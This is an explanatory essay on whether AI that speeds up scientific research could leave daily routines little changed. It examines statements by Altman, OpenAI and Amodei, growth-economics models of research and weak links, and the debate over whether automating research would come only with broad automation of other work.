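# Whether superhuman science can coexist with a little-changed daily life

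## The claim, and what would count as a little-changed life

Several leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies expect their systems to do decades' worth of scientific research within a few years. Some of them also expect most people to go on living much as they do now. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made both predictions repeatedly since early 2025. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has written in detail about how far AI might speed up research and what would hold it back. Whether both predictions can come true depends partly on economics and engineering, and partly on what counts as a little-changed life.

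Superhuman science here means research by AI systems that produces results beyond what the best human researchers reach in the same time. Superintelligence is broader. It means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including law, management and accounting as well as research. A world could in principle have superhuman science without superintelligence. Altman usually talks about superintelligence, though he tends to put faster science first among its benefits.

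### What Altman and OpenAI predict

In the February essay *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) loosely defined artificial general intelligence as a system able to tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. He thought some industries would change very little, while science would probably move much faster than today, an effect that might surpass everything else. He expected daily life to go on "mostly the same in the short run", with people in 2025 mostly spending their time as they had in 2024, falling in love, starting families, arguing online and hiking. That forecast covers only one year, and for the longer run he expected "huge" changes to society and the economy, and work that might not look much like today's jobs. He also warned that the balance of power between capital and labour could easily go wrong, and that governments might have to step in early.

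By June 2025 the time frame had lengthened to a decade. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman imagined AI doing ten years of research in one year, or in one month. He wrote that in the most important ways the 2030s "may not be wildly different", because family love, creative pursuits, games and swimming in lakes will all carry on. But he added that in other ways, also very important, the decade will probably be wildly different from any before it. He expected "whole classes of jobs going away" and a new social contract (the basic terms on which a society shares out work, income and security), which would arrive through gradual changes that add up over a few decades. He also described robots that dig minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, which would transform a good deal of ordinary work. The same month, he told his brother Jack Altman that there could be superintelligence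 with people still "living the same lives".

The idea became a company position in November 2025, when OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) forecast that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. It also predicted that day-to-day life would "still feel surprisingly constant" because the way people live has a lot of inertia. The only evidence it gives is that computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to imitate a human in conversation, and not much about the world changed. The company acknowledges, however, that the economic transition may be very difficult in some ways and that the "fundamental socioeconomic contract" may have to change.

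OpenAI does not commit to a view on speed either. It describes two schools of thought. One holds that AI is a "normal technology" that society will absorb as it did the printing press and the internet. The other expects superintelligence to develop and spread faster than anything humanity has seen, in which case OpenAI concedes that society may struggle to adapt in the usual way. Daily life seems unlikely to stay constant in a society that is struggling to adapt, and OpenAI does not argue that it would.

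Altman's interviews have the same two sides. In August 2025 he told a podcast that "some classes of jobs will totally go away" and also called new graduates the luckiest in history (Fortune, 2025). In December he told a television audience that the rate of change worried him (Fore, 2025, *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*). In March 2026 he told an infrastructure conference that AI is upsetting the balance between labour and capital and that nobody knows what to do about it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). Futurism's *Honest Man* quotes him describing this as "a real change to how capitalism has worked". Altman expects large changes in work and income, and expects people to find them manageable, so it would be unfair to present him as promising that nothing will happen.

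### The inertia Altman did not expect

Economists use the word diffusion for the spread of a technology from its first working use to ordinary use across firms and households. Diffusion can lag far behind invention, and Altman now says he underestimated how far. In an interview with the podcaster David Senra, released on 23 August 2026, he said that after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he had expected much more disruption very quickly, with the software business open to newcomers straight away, as Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* reports. He told Senra he had missed that "the economy just has so much inertia", with people continuing to buy from the same company and do the same things. He thinks this will make the transition smoother and slower, which he welcomes, but it also means that the industry has been "too ambitious on timelines". He said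 changing people's behaviour is "much harder than the tech nerds realize", a line also reported in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time*.

His best example was himself. He said he has used computers the same way for twenty years. Although he now has Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, he still pastes text between messaging apps and scrolls through his inbox looking for the least painful message to open. If the head of the company that makes the tool has not reorganized his working day around it, slow uptake elsewhere is not surprising. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* gives the fullest account of these remarks.

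There are reasons to doubt how much Altman's admission shows. The Next Web points out that he did not say how far out the timelines now are, or which of OpenAI's forecasts he considers wrong. He also has reasons to describe a gentle transition, because OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 and faces public hostility to AI. Gizmodo calls his argument a camouflaged sales pitch. The experience he draws on is also narrow, since it concerns how quickly businesses switched software suppliers after GPT-4, which was not a superhuman scientist.

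Jez Corden, who wrote the Windows Central article, offers a rival explanation. He suspects that there is less inertia than Altman supposes and that most people do not find the products very useful, because the products make things up and lose nuance. If Corden is right, the calm since 2023 is weak evidence of what will follow once the systems become reliable. Altman half agrees. In the same interview in which he blamed inertia, he told Senra that all the technological pieces exist, that AI has still not had its "iPhone moment", and that this is mostly a failure of product design. A single good product could fix a design failure quickly, whereas habits change slowly, so the two explanations imply different futures.

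### Amodei's compressed century

*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay, gives the most careful statement of the scientific half of the claim. It starts from "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He guesses that once it exists, biology and medicine could go through a compressed century, making the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

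The tenfold figure rests on Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once. Amodei therefore estimates that more and better researchers should increase the rate of discovery by ten times or more.

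Amodei does not put the speedup at a hundred times because of a bottleneck, a step that limits the speed of a whole process however fast the other steps become. Suppose a project takes ten years, four of them spent on thinking and analysis and six on growing cells and following patients. A machine that does all the thinking in an afternoon cuts the project to six years, and a machine twice as clever still needs six. But it can run many projects at once. This is why Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one.

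He lists five factors that limit what intelligence can speed up.

- The pace of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own rate, so an animal experiment can take months however quickly the scientist thinks.
- Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting under each other's gravity, even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today.
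- Human constraints. The law requires clinical trials before a drug goes on sale, and no amount of cleverness makes it legal to skip them.
- Physical law. A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before they become unreliable.

Most of these limits loosen with time. Researchers might learn to do experiments in a dish that now require live animals, build a bigger accelerator, or improve how trials work. Amodei expects intelligence to be heavily bottlenecked at first but to get around more of these limits over time, except those set by physical law.

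The fourth limit bears most directly on daily life because Amodei includes in it people's willingness to change their habits, which is the same inertia Altman describes. Amodei still expects large changes if the compressed century happens. He predicts the end of most cancer, with deaths and new cases perhaps down by 95 percent or more, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease, cures for most mental illness, and a lifespan of about 150 years. He adds that new medicines, once developed, have an unusually good record of reaching patients compared with other technologies. He also warns that the list follows no rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. He grants that after a revolution in mental health the world might not look different "on the outside", though people's experience of it would be far better, which suggests that appearances are a poor guide to how much has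 changed.

### Four measures of daily life

How life feels is also a poor test of the claim. OpenAI forecasts that life will *feel* constant, but Altman writes in *The Gentle Singularity* that "wonders become routine", which might make life feel constant in almost any case. People who get used to each change will report continuity even when the changes are very large. A test therefore needs measures that an outside observer can check, and four such measures cover most of what the statements above are about.

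The first is time use, or how many hours people spend on paid work, housework, caring for others, sleep and leisure. Altman's comparison of 2025 with 2024 is a prediction about time use. He made another in a July 2026 interview. *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the interview, summarises him as saying that the four-hour working week never arrived and that people will be busier in a world with superintelligence.

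The second measure is work, meaning which jobs exist, who can get them and what they pay. Work can change a lot even when working hours don't. An accountant who loses their job and becomes a care home worker may still leave home at eight and return at six.

The third measure is goods and care, meaning what people can buy, at what price, and which illnesses doctors can prevent or treat. In *Three Observations*, Altman expects the prices of many goods to fall dramatically, while the prices of land and luxuries may rise even more steeply. That would benefit homeowners more than people hoping to buy a home. Amodei's forecasts fall almost entirely under this measure.

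The last is the reliability of basic services: whether electricity, water, payments, hospitals and communications work when people need them. Unlike the others, it can change for people who never use an AI product. A household that ignores AI may still lose access to its bank account because somebody else used AI to attack the bank. OpenAI makes a related point when it compares AI with the early internet, which became safe enough to rely on only after a cybersecurity industry had developed.

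Daily life is always changing, so a reasonable standard for "little changed" is that a measure moves no faster than it did in the decades before AI. Averages can also hide large changes for a minority. If nine people in ten kept their routines and the tenth lost an entire occupation, the country would look stable in most statistics. Altman's texts predict something like this.

### Three readings of the claim

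These measures let us separate three versions of the claim that life will go on much as before. The survival reading is that people will still have lasting ties and pleasures, such as families, friends, games and lakes. The lag reading is that routines, including hours, jobs, purchases and services, will change, but some years after the science does. The permanence reading, by far the boldest, is that routines will stay as they are indefinitely, however far the science goes.

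Soon after Altman's June essay appeared, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the survival reading in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He observes that people in 1000 BCE also loved their families, played games and swam in lakes, and that people in 100,000 BCE plausibly did too. A standard that counts life today as "not wildly different" from life in the Stone Age excludes almost nothing. He concludes that Altman is in effect asserting that people in the 2030s will be alive, and adds that he hopes they will be.

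The objection is sound, and the survival reading predicts almost nothing on the four measures. The aside about being alive shows that the reading still has some content, however. Mowshowitz thinks that the default outcome of superintelligence is bad, and that nobody adapts to something that kills them or takes the resources they live on. The survival of ordinary human pleasures is a substantial prediction for readers who share those fears, though it has almost no content for readers who want to know about jobs, hospitals and working hours.

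Mowshowitz also disputes Altman's expectation that people will find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. He argues that earlier machines were tools, whereas a superintelligence would also do the new jobs better, except where the point of the job is that a human does it. The present calm doesn't reassure him, because he thinks people are busy and ignore all but a few easy uses of AI, not that they have grown used to it. That is also a lag, but one in which unused capability builds up, and it could end abruptly.

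The statements sort as follows.

| Statement | What it predicts for daily life | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, *Three Observations*, February 2025 | People spend 2025 much as they spent 2024; huge changes come later | Lag |
| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity*, June 2025 | Families, creativity, games and lakes in the 2030s | Survival |
| Altman to Jack Altman, June 2025 | Superintelligence could exist with people "living the same lives" | Permanence if taken literally, but he named no period, so lag also fits |
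| OpenAI, November 2025 | Life feels constant through the next few years of rapid progress | Lag |
| Altman to Senra, August 2026 | Inertia makes the transition "smoother and slower" | Lag |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Most disease gone within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI | None of the three on care; he expects fast change there |

Most of what Altman and OpenAI have said therefore amounts to a claim about delay. Its significance depends on how long the delay would be, which none of the statements specifies. A thirty-year delay would let a generation retire before its occupation disappeared, but a three-year delay would end before a new student could finish a degree.

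The permanence reading has very little support. Besides the remark to Jack Altman, the closest thing to it is a sentence in *The Gentle Singularity* where Sam Altman supposes that many people will *choose* to live in much the same way while others connect their brains to computers. Choice could keep routines in place long after every technical obstacle had gone. But people can keep an old way of life only while they can pay for it, and most people rely on a job for that, possibly one in the classes of jobs that Altman expects to disappear.

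## What growth models say about faster research

Growth economics is one way to estimate how far changes in daily routine might lag behind faster science. Research produces new knowledge, which raises productivity, the output from an hour of work. Productivity limits what households can buy and how many hours they must work to pay for it.

History gives some reason to expect a long delay. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Electric light, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time without visibly changing the long-run rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of the published essay, raises the possibility that the economy needed all these inventions just to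 keep growing at 2 percent. AI might then be the next invention that keeps growth going. Jones thinks AI may well speed growth up, but slowly, and he bases this on two pieces of theory.

### The ideas production function

The first piece describes how research effort turns into knowledge. Economists call it the ideas production function:

new knowledge per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ

- Q is the stock of existing knowledge.
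- R is research effort, which some models count in researchers and others in money spent on research.
- q is a constant that converts effort into ideas.
- λ (lambda) captures duplication. At 1, twice the effort brings twice the discoveries. Below 1, it brings less than twice, because researchers repeat one another's work.
- φ (phi) captures the effect of past discoveries on the next one. A positive value means that knowledge makes further discovery easier. A negative value means that the easy ideas go first and the rest are harder to find.

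If AI raises research effort a hundredfold, discoveries come a hundred times as fast when λ is 1, but only ten times as fast (the square root of 100) when λ is 0.5. The value of λ can be below 1 because teams working at the same time will often chase the same promising result, and the second team to reach it adds little.

The value of λ for AI researchers is uncertain. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the project would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the computing power. That guess implies a λ of about 0.7, at which a hundredfold rise in effort brings a 25-fold rise in discovery, but it comes from one engineer and covers only one field.

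Evidence from working scientists suggests that AI tools can either narrow or broaden the range of topics researchers study. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 percent. It also cites evidence that basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased after the arrival of AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

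The other exponent, φ, matters more as time passes. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set it at −2, following earlier work on whether ideas are getting harder to find. At that value, each doubling of knowledge cuts the growth rate that a given effort can sustain to an eighth. If knowledge has been growing at 1 percent a year, and discovery suddenly becomes ten times faster and effort then stays at its new level, knowledge grows at 10 percent at first. It doubles in about 23 years, by which time growth has fallen to 1.25 percent. Growth falls this quickly because doing ten years' research in each year, as Altman imagines, also means reaching the harder problems ten times sooner.

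### Weak links

Discoveries raise output only where production can use them. The second piece of theory explains this limit through weak links. These are tasks that cannot be replaced by doing more of other tasks, so the least productive ones hold down total output. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a model of development on this idea. He named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger and would have done so however well its other parts worked.

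Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the idea to AI, treating it as the latest stage in two centuries of automation. They connect automation to Baumol's cost disease. When machines make some goods very cheap, people don't buy proportionately more of them, so spending shifts towards whatever remains expensive. Agriculture, for example, is now a tiny share of the economy because farming became so productive. Growth therefore depends increasingly on essential work that is hard to improve.

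The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily buyers or firms switch between tasks when relative prices change. If σ is 0.5 and one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, its relative use rises by only about 5 percent. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even when some tasks can be done in unlimited amounts.

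Suppose a product needs 100 tasks, all equally productive at the start, and σ is 0.5. The arithmetic is then the same as for a job with 100 consecutive steps that each take an hour. If a machine makes five steps instantaneous, the job takes 95 hours instead of 100, and output rises by a factor of 100/95, or about 1.05. If it makes 50 steps instantaneous, output doubles. If it makes 95 instantaneous, the job takes five hours and output is 20 times as high. In general, making a share s of the tasks infinitely productive multiplies output by 1/(1−s).

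Jones and Tonetti give a formula for any σ below 1. The multiplier is 1/(1−s) raised to the power σ/(1−σ), where s is strictly the tasks' share of costs. At their preferred σ of 0.3, the gains are much smaller. The last column below adds time to the example, assuming that σ is 0.5 and that machines take over 2 percent of the original tasks every year.

| Share of tasks made infinitely productive | Output multiplier, σ = 0.5 | Output multiplier, σ = 0.3 | Growth rate at that point |
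|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.02 | 2.1% a year |
| 50% | 2 | 1.35 | 4% a year |
| 80% | 5 | 2 | 10% a year |
| 95% | 20 | 3.6 | 40% a year |

The same formula therefore gives little change early and abrupt change late, and the first decade provides no warning of what follows. In the first ten years output rises by a quarter, close to what ordinary growth would have produced. Much later, output quadruples in seven and a half years as the automated share rises from 80 to 95 percent.

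But the abrupt ending depends on automation keeping a steady pace. If machines instead take over 2 percent of the *remaining* human tasks each year, because the hardest ones take longest to automate, growth stays at about 2 percent throughout. Aghion and colleagues show that an economy can approach complete automation in this way and still grow at a constant rate. Whether change will be gradual therefore depends on whether automation slows down as it reaches the hardest tasks, which the formula alone doesn't determine.

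The example also assumes that people whose tasks disappear do no other work, which understates the possible gains. If people did all the tasks at the start, and everyone freed could immediately do the remaining work equally well, the multipliers at σ = 0.5 would be squared, giving 4 for half the tasks and 400 for 95 percent. But an accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician, so the true multipliers probably lie between the original and squared values, and the speed of retraining affects how soon the gains arrive.

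### Jones and Tonetti's projection

Jones and Tonetti first apply the static formula to software, which accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy. Unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and by less at σ = 0.3. They then apply it to machines doing all cognitive work with infinite productivity. They count this work as half of what the economy pays to labour, or a third of GDP. Output rises by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3 but more than triples at σ = 0.75, so the modest result depends on σ being well below 1.

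In one model used to project growth, the same process automates research and ordinary production. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output, and part of that output pays for research into still better machines. When the model is fitted to American data since 1950, machines across private business improve at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. In the computer industry, the difference is 9.5 points. The share of tasks that machines perform rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023.

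That last estimate is the weakest part of the calibration, because Jones and Tonetti obtained it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. They find that if the true rate of automation in private business were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the smallest gap consistent with the data would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Their account of the past would then lose most of its support.

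Jones and Tonetti run the model forward under two assumptions. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. They also vary how automation ends: people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, their share shrinks towards zero, or machines eventually do everything. The three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so no one could tell from the 2026 productivity figures which one the economy is on.

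In the second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so this result means that growth becomes too fast for the equations to describe. This version also starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual rate, so it is better read as an extreme case than as a forecast from current conditions.

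The difference between these futures comes largely from how quickly machines take over the remaining human tasks. They initially take over about 1.7 percent of those tasks each year in the slow version and about 4 percent in the fast version. The feedback between automation and research is slightly too weak to sustain itself at the lower rate, but well above that threshold at the higher one.

Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and some have since changed. In February, Marginal Revolution (2026) posted an abstract of the same paper that put the advantage of machines over people at 5 points a year or more. The March version puts it at 3 or more. Jones showed newer runs in a talk in May. In these, growth in the fast case climbs to 13 percent, which Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates to 2040, while the slow case hardly changed.

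The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak, accepts the model's structure but disputes its inputs. He or she expects general-purpose robots to match human workers around the end of this decade, after which the remaining weak links would be things like energy, and σ for human tasks would hardly matter. On those assumptions, growth would be at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The blogger also notes that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. This is a fair criticism of the slow projection, but the robot forecast extends trends in cognitive benchmarks to physical work, and those trends don't establish that physical work will follow them.

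In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to their views on weak links. Economists treat weak links as serious constraints, whereas company leaders expect AI to remove them.

### When machines do only the research

Superhuman science without broad automation is a special case of these models, in which machines do the research and people still do everything else. Aghion and colleagues work through an example of almost exactly this case. People make all the goods and machines produce all the ideas, yet income becomes infinite in a finite time.

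Two assumptions produce that outcome. The first is that φ is above zero, so that knowledge makes further discovery easier. If φ is −2, the value in Jones and Tonetti's model, growth slows in the same equations. The second is that each new idea makes every worker more productive, the nurse as much as the chip designer, which leaves no weak links in production. Anyone who expects superhuman science to transform life by itself has to defend both assumptions, and the second looks doubtful for much of the work done by hand or face to face.

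Research can have its own weak links. Jones observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Aghion and colleagues find that if some research tasks still need people and σ is below 1, the shortage of researchers prevents explosive growth. But Bazzichi and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Davidson and co-authors in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

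### What tenfold research would add

A simpler calculation shows how faster science might affect growth in an otherwise unchanged economy. Suppose productivity grows by 1.5 percent a year and research supplies a fifth of that growth, or 0.3 percentage points. The one-fifth share is an assumption, though Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett have tried to estimate the true share. The other 1.2 points come from sources such as more equipment, better training and better management. If discovery becomes ten times faster, research contributes 3 points instead of 0.3, and total growth rises to 4.2 percent.

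Output per hour takes about 47 years to double at 1.5 percent annual growth and about 17 years at 4.2 percent. After ten years at the new rate, it would be 51 percent higher, compared with 16 percent at the old rate. That is very fast for a rich country, and people would feel it within a decade, but it is much less than a tenfold change.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions. "Tenfold" refers to discoveries, not research effort. With λ at 0.5, ten times the effort would bring only about 3.2 times the discoveries and total growth of about 2.1 percent. If research accounts for half of productivity growth, ten times the discoveries would bring growth of more than 8 percent. The calculation also assumes that firms put discoveries to use as quickly as they do now, that weak links do not keep the extra ideas from raising output, and that new ideas do not get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.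 If any of these assumptions fails, growth will be lower or will arrive later.

The estimate could also be too low, because it holds the other 1.2 points of growth fixed and so assumes that AI has no effect on the rest of the economy. If the same systems can also run warehouses, keep accounts and manage building sites, or if their research produces robots that can, that part of growth will rise as well. The 4.2 percent figure therefore describes superhuman science with little broad automation, and is not a forecast of everything AI might do.

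### Low estimates and explosive ones

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a much lower estimate. According to Jones and Tonetti, his 2024 paper estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity over the following decade, or less than 1 percent in total. Total factor productivity is the part of growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain.

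Bazzichi and colleagues explain that Acemoglu reaches his estimate by combining estimates of which tasks AI can affect with evidence on how much it saves. Only a limited share of tasks is profitable to automate, and most of the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy for AI, so he expects smaller savings from harder ones. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's estimate.

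Acemoglu's estimate is a reasonable guide to what cheaper office work might contribute over a decade if AI stays close to the systems of 2024. But it counts only savings on work that people already do and leaves out new drugs or batteries that AI discovers, so it offers little evidence about superhuman science.

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The simulation has three linked parts. Investment buys chips and better algorithms, which increase effective computing power. That computing power determines what share of human tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. The extra output then pays for more investment, and the cycle repeats. Users set how difficult full automation is, how much it costs to expand computing capacity and how easily tasks can substitute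 for one another. Jones and Tonetti place this model among the works that raise the possibility of explosive growth.

*GATE* also limits technological progress to AI hardware and software, so AI in the model cannot speed up research in medicine, materials or any other field. All the additional growth comes from broad automation of human work, so the model's predictions of rapid growth cannot be used to estimate what superhuman science would do alone. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out general research may make their results too conservative, and explain that including it would often produce runaway growth that their method cannot handle.

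Other omissions have the opposite effect. *GATE* does not separate physical from cognitive tasks, even though its authors acknowledge that AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world. It also leaves out a possible shortage of training data and rules that might reserve some work, such as judging court cases, for people. Displaced workers either move smoothly into other tasks or leave work permanently, with no retraining or job search. A benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions, so the model has no wages, prices or competing companies.

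In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, two of the same authors, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), judge explosive growth by the end of the century "about as likely as not" if AI automates nearly everything. Inference Magazine, which counts growth of 20 percent a year or more as explosive, reads these odds as applying to growth above 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu reply to the weak-links objection that even if regulation, or a preference for human service, protects large areas of work, output could still rise enormously before those areas limited it. The formula supports this at σ = 0.5, where automating 95 percent of tasks multiplies output by 20, but at σ = 0.3 the multiplier is only 3.6.

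Inference Magazine's own model falls between the extremes. It estimates that AI could add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future. The magazine expects the lower end of that range because of bottlenecks, and it expects most people to manage teams of AI agents instead of losing their jobs.

### From output to daily routine

Even a correct growth forecast would not be enough to predict how people live. Inference Magazine reports that American workers averaged 60 to 70 hours a week in 1870 and average 35 today. Over roughly the same period, growth of 2 percent a year raised average income almost twentyfold. Hours fell by about half, so people took most of the gain as goods and services. They could choose differently next time, but *GATE* does not model the choice between consumption and leisure, so it cannot predict whether a richer population would work less.

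Automation also affects jobs differently from output. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and weak links apply inside it too. Jones gives the example of radiologists. Machines can read many scans, yet radiologists are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Automating three quarters of a job can make the remaining quarter more valuable, but wages fall once a machine does the whole job, as may happen to drivers. A worker's pay could therefore rise for years before they suddenly lose the occupation.

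Some of the largest changes to goods and care might barely show up in output. Conversable Economist suggests that if AI research gave the average person now alive several more decades of healthy life, that could matter more than all its effects on economic growth. Medicine could therefore make a century's progress in much less time while the economy grew at an ordinary rate.

The reliability of basic services could change first. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its dangers, because damage to a single link can disable the whole chain. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

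## Whether AI that can do research would soon do everything else

The growth models allow for a world in which machines do the research and people do nearly everything else. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that such a world would ever exist. Their argument, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, is the strongest case against superhuman science alongside a little-changed daily life. (R&D is research and development.) It has six steps:

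1. Most of a researcher's job is something other than abstract reasoning. Researchers handle materials, run equipment, direct long projects and work with colleagues.
2. An AI that did the whole job would therefore need to plan over months, keep track of what happened earlier in a project, interpret images and instruments, operate ordinary software and coordinate with people. In laboratory sciences it would also need to act in the physical world.
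3. Most other jobs draw on the same abilities and usually demand less of them.
4. So an AI that could replace researchers entirely could also replace most other workers.
5. Employers spend far more on ordinary labour than on research, so they would put such a system to ordinary work as soon as it was good enough.
6. Full automation of research would therefore arrive together with broad automation, or after much of it.

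To show how little of research is pure reasoning, Erdil and Barnett looked at medical scientists in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They judged that abstract reasoning alone, which includes writing, coding and mathematics, would be enough for 6 of the 14 listed tasks, and for only one of the five most important. The most important task is following safety procedures with toxic materials. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, with similar results. Some of the labels are debatable. For instance, teaching laboratory procedures to doctors counts as abstract reasoning, but planning a study of a disease does not. Still, even if a few labels changed, the job would include physical work with tissue samples and microscopes.

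Erdil and Barnett therefore expect shop workers, estate agents and IT staff to feel the effects of AI first, in disruptive waves over several years or even decades, with medicine and technology accelerating only afterwards. Altman, by contrast, expects science to speed up while daily routines stay much the same.

### What research and ordinary labour are worth

US labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of that to privately funded R&D. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 points for public research, which accounts for only a quarter of R&D spending but probably brings wider benefits per dollar. R&D therefore explains about 0.4 points, or about 20 percent of the growth. Investment in equipment and buildings explains around half, and the rest comes from sources such as better management, learning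 by doing and firms copying one another.

They also estimate that 10 percent more labour would raise US output by about 6 percent, while 10 percent more R&D would raise it by little more than 1 percent. Even if R&D drove all growth in total factor productivity, its effect would be only about half that of labour. They accept that automating research alone would still add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

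If AI were excellent at research but poor at everything else, companies that sell AI would earn a great deal by fixing the weakness, which could shorten the time it lasted. A firm that cuts its wage bill keeps the savings, at least until its competitors do the same, while a firm that makes a discovery captures only part of its value because others copy it. These incentives don't determine which work AI will master first, since valuable work can be hard to automate.

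AI research might be an exception. If AI systems could improve their own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, each improvement would allow more AI researchers to run, and capabilities might get far ahead of anything the rest of the economy had adopted. Epoch AI puts the odds of this "software-only singularity" at about even if research effort is the only input. But AI research also needs experiments, which require computing power. If effort and experiments substitute for each other about as poorly as labour and machinery do in American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution is about 0.7, the loop would die out before software had become ten times more efficient. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that they know of no good estimate of this elasticity for AI research.

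### The critics' case for research first

Critics have disputed the order of events more than the arithmetic, arguing that AI research may be easy to automate early. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them is worthwhile even if the first capable systems cost a lot to run. AI companies understand this work better than any other and have years of internal records to train systems on. Few regulations require humans to do the research. Governments competing for military advantage may also steer AI towards chips, cyber operations and weapons before consumer services.

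The most useful objection is that research can tolerate more errors than many other jobs. Scientific progress depends on the best ideas, and bad ones do little harm if somebody catches them, whereas a surgeon has to avoid mistakes every time. Suppose a system finds a valid proof in one attempt out of a hundred, and a computer can check each attempt. If the attempts are independent, 300 of them give about a 95 percent chance of success. But if the same system runs a 20-step payroll and gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it completes the whole payroll without an error only 36 percent of the time. It could therefore be a superhuman mathematician and still be too unreliable to run a payroll unsupervised.

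Another criticism is that Erdil and Barnett treat jobs as either automated or not, and neglect what people and AI can do together. This is the weakest point in their case, because superhuman science doesn't require fully automating the researcher's job. A laboratory in which AI chose the experiments and technicians ran them might outperform every laboratory run by people alone, even if none of its machines could do a job such as stocking shelves.

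Erdil and Barnett answer that ready-made code libraries, laboratory equipment and early AI coding tools have all automated parts of research but sped up discovery only marginally, as one would expect if the remaining human tasks are weak links. Critics respond that the coding tools became very good only recently and that many organisations have yet to adjust to them. The mathematical results of autumn 2026, which came after this exchange, support the critics, at least in a field that needs no laboratory.

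Some critics also object that economic output leaves out much of the value of a medical advance. Barnett has replied that his claim is about what drives technological progress. He thinks progress depends on infrastructure, tools and ordinary labour as well as explicit research, so automating research alone would raise output much less than automating labour broadly. He expects AI eventually to match people at virtually everything, and sees no conflict between that and his thesis. His reply addresses the question of output but is of limited use on the question of care.

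### Whether capable AI would remove its own barriers

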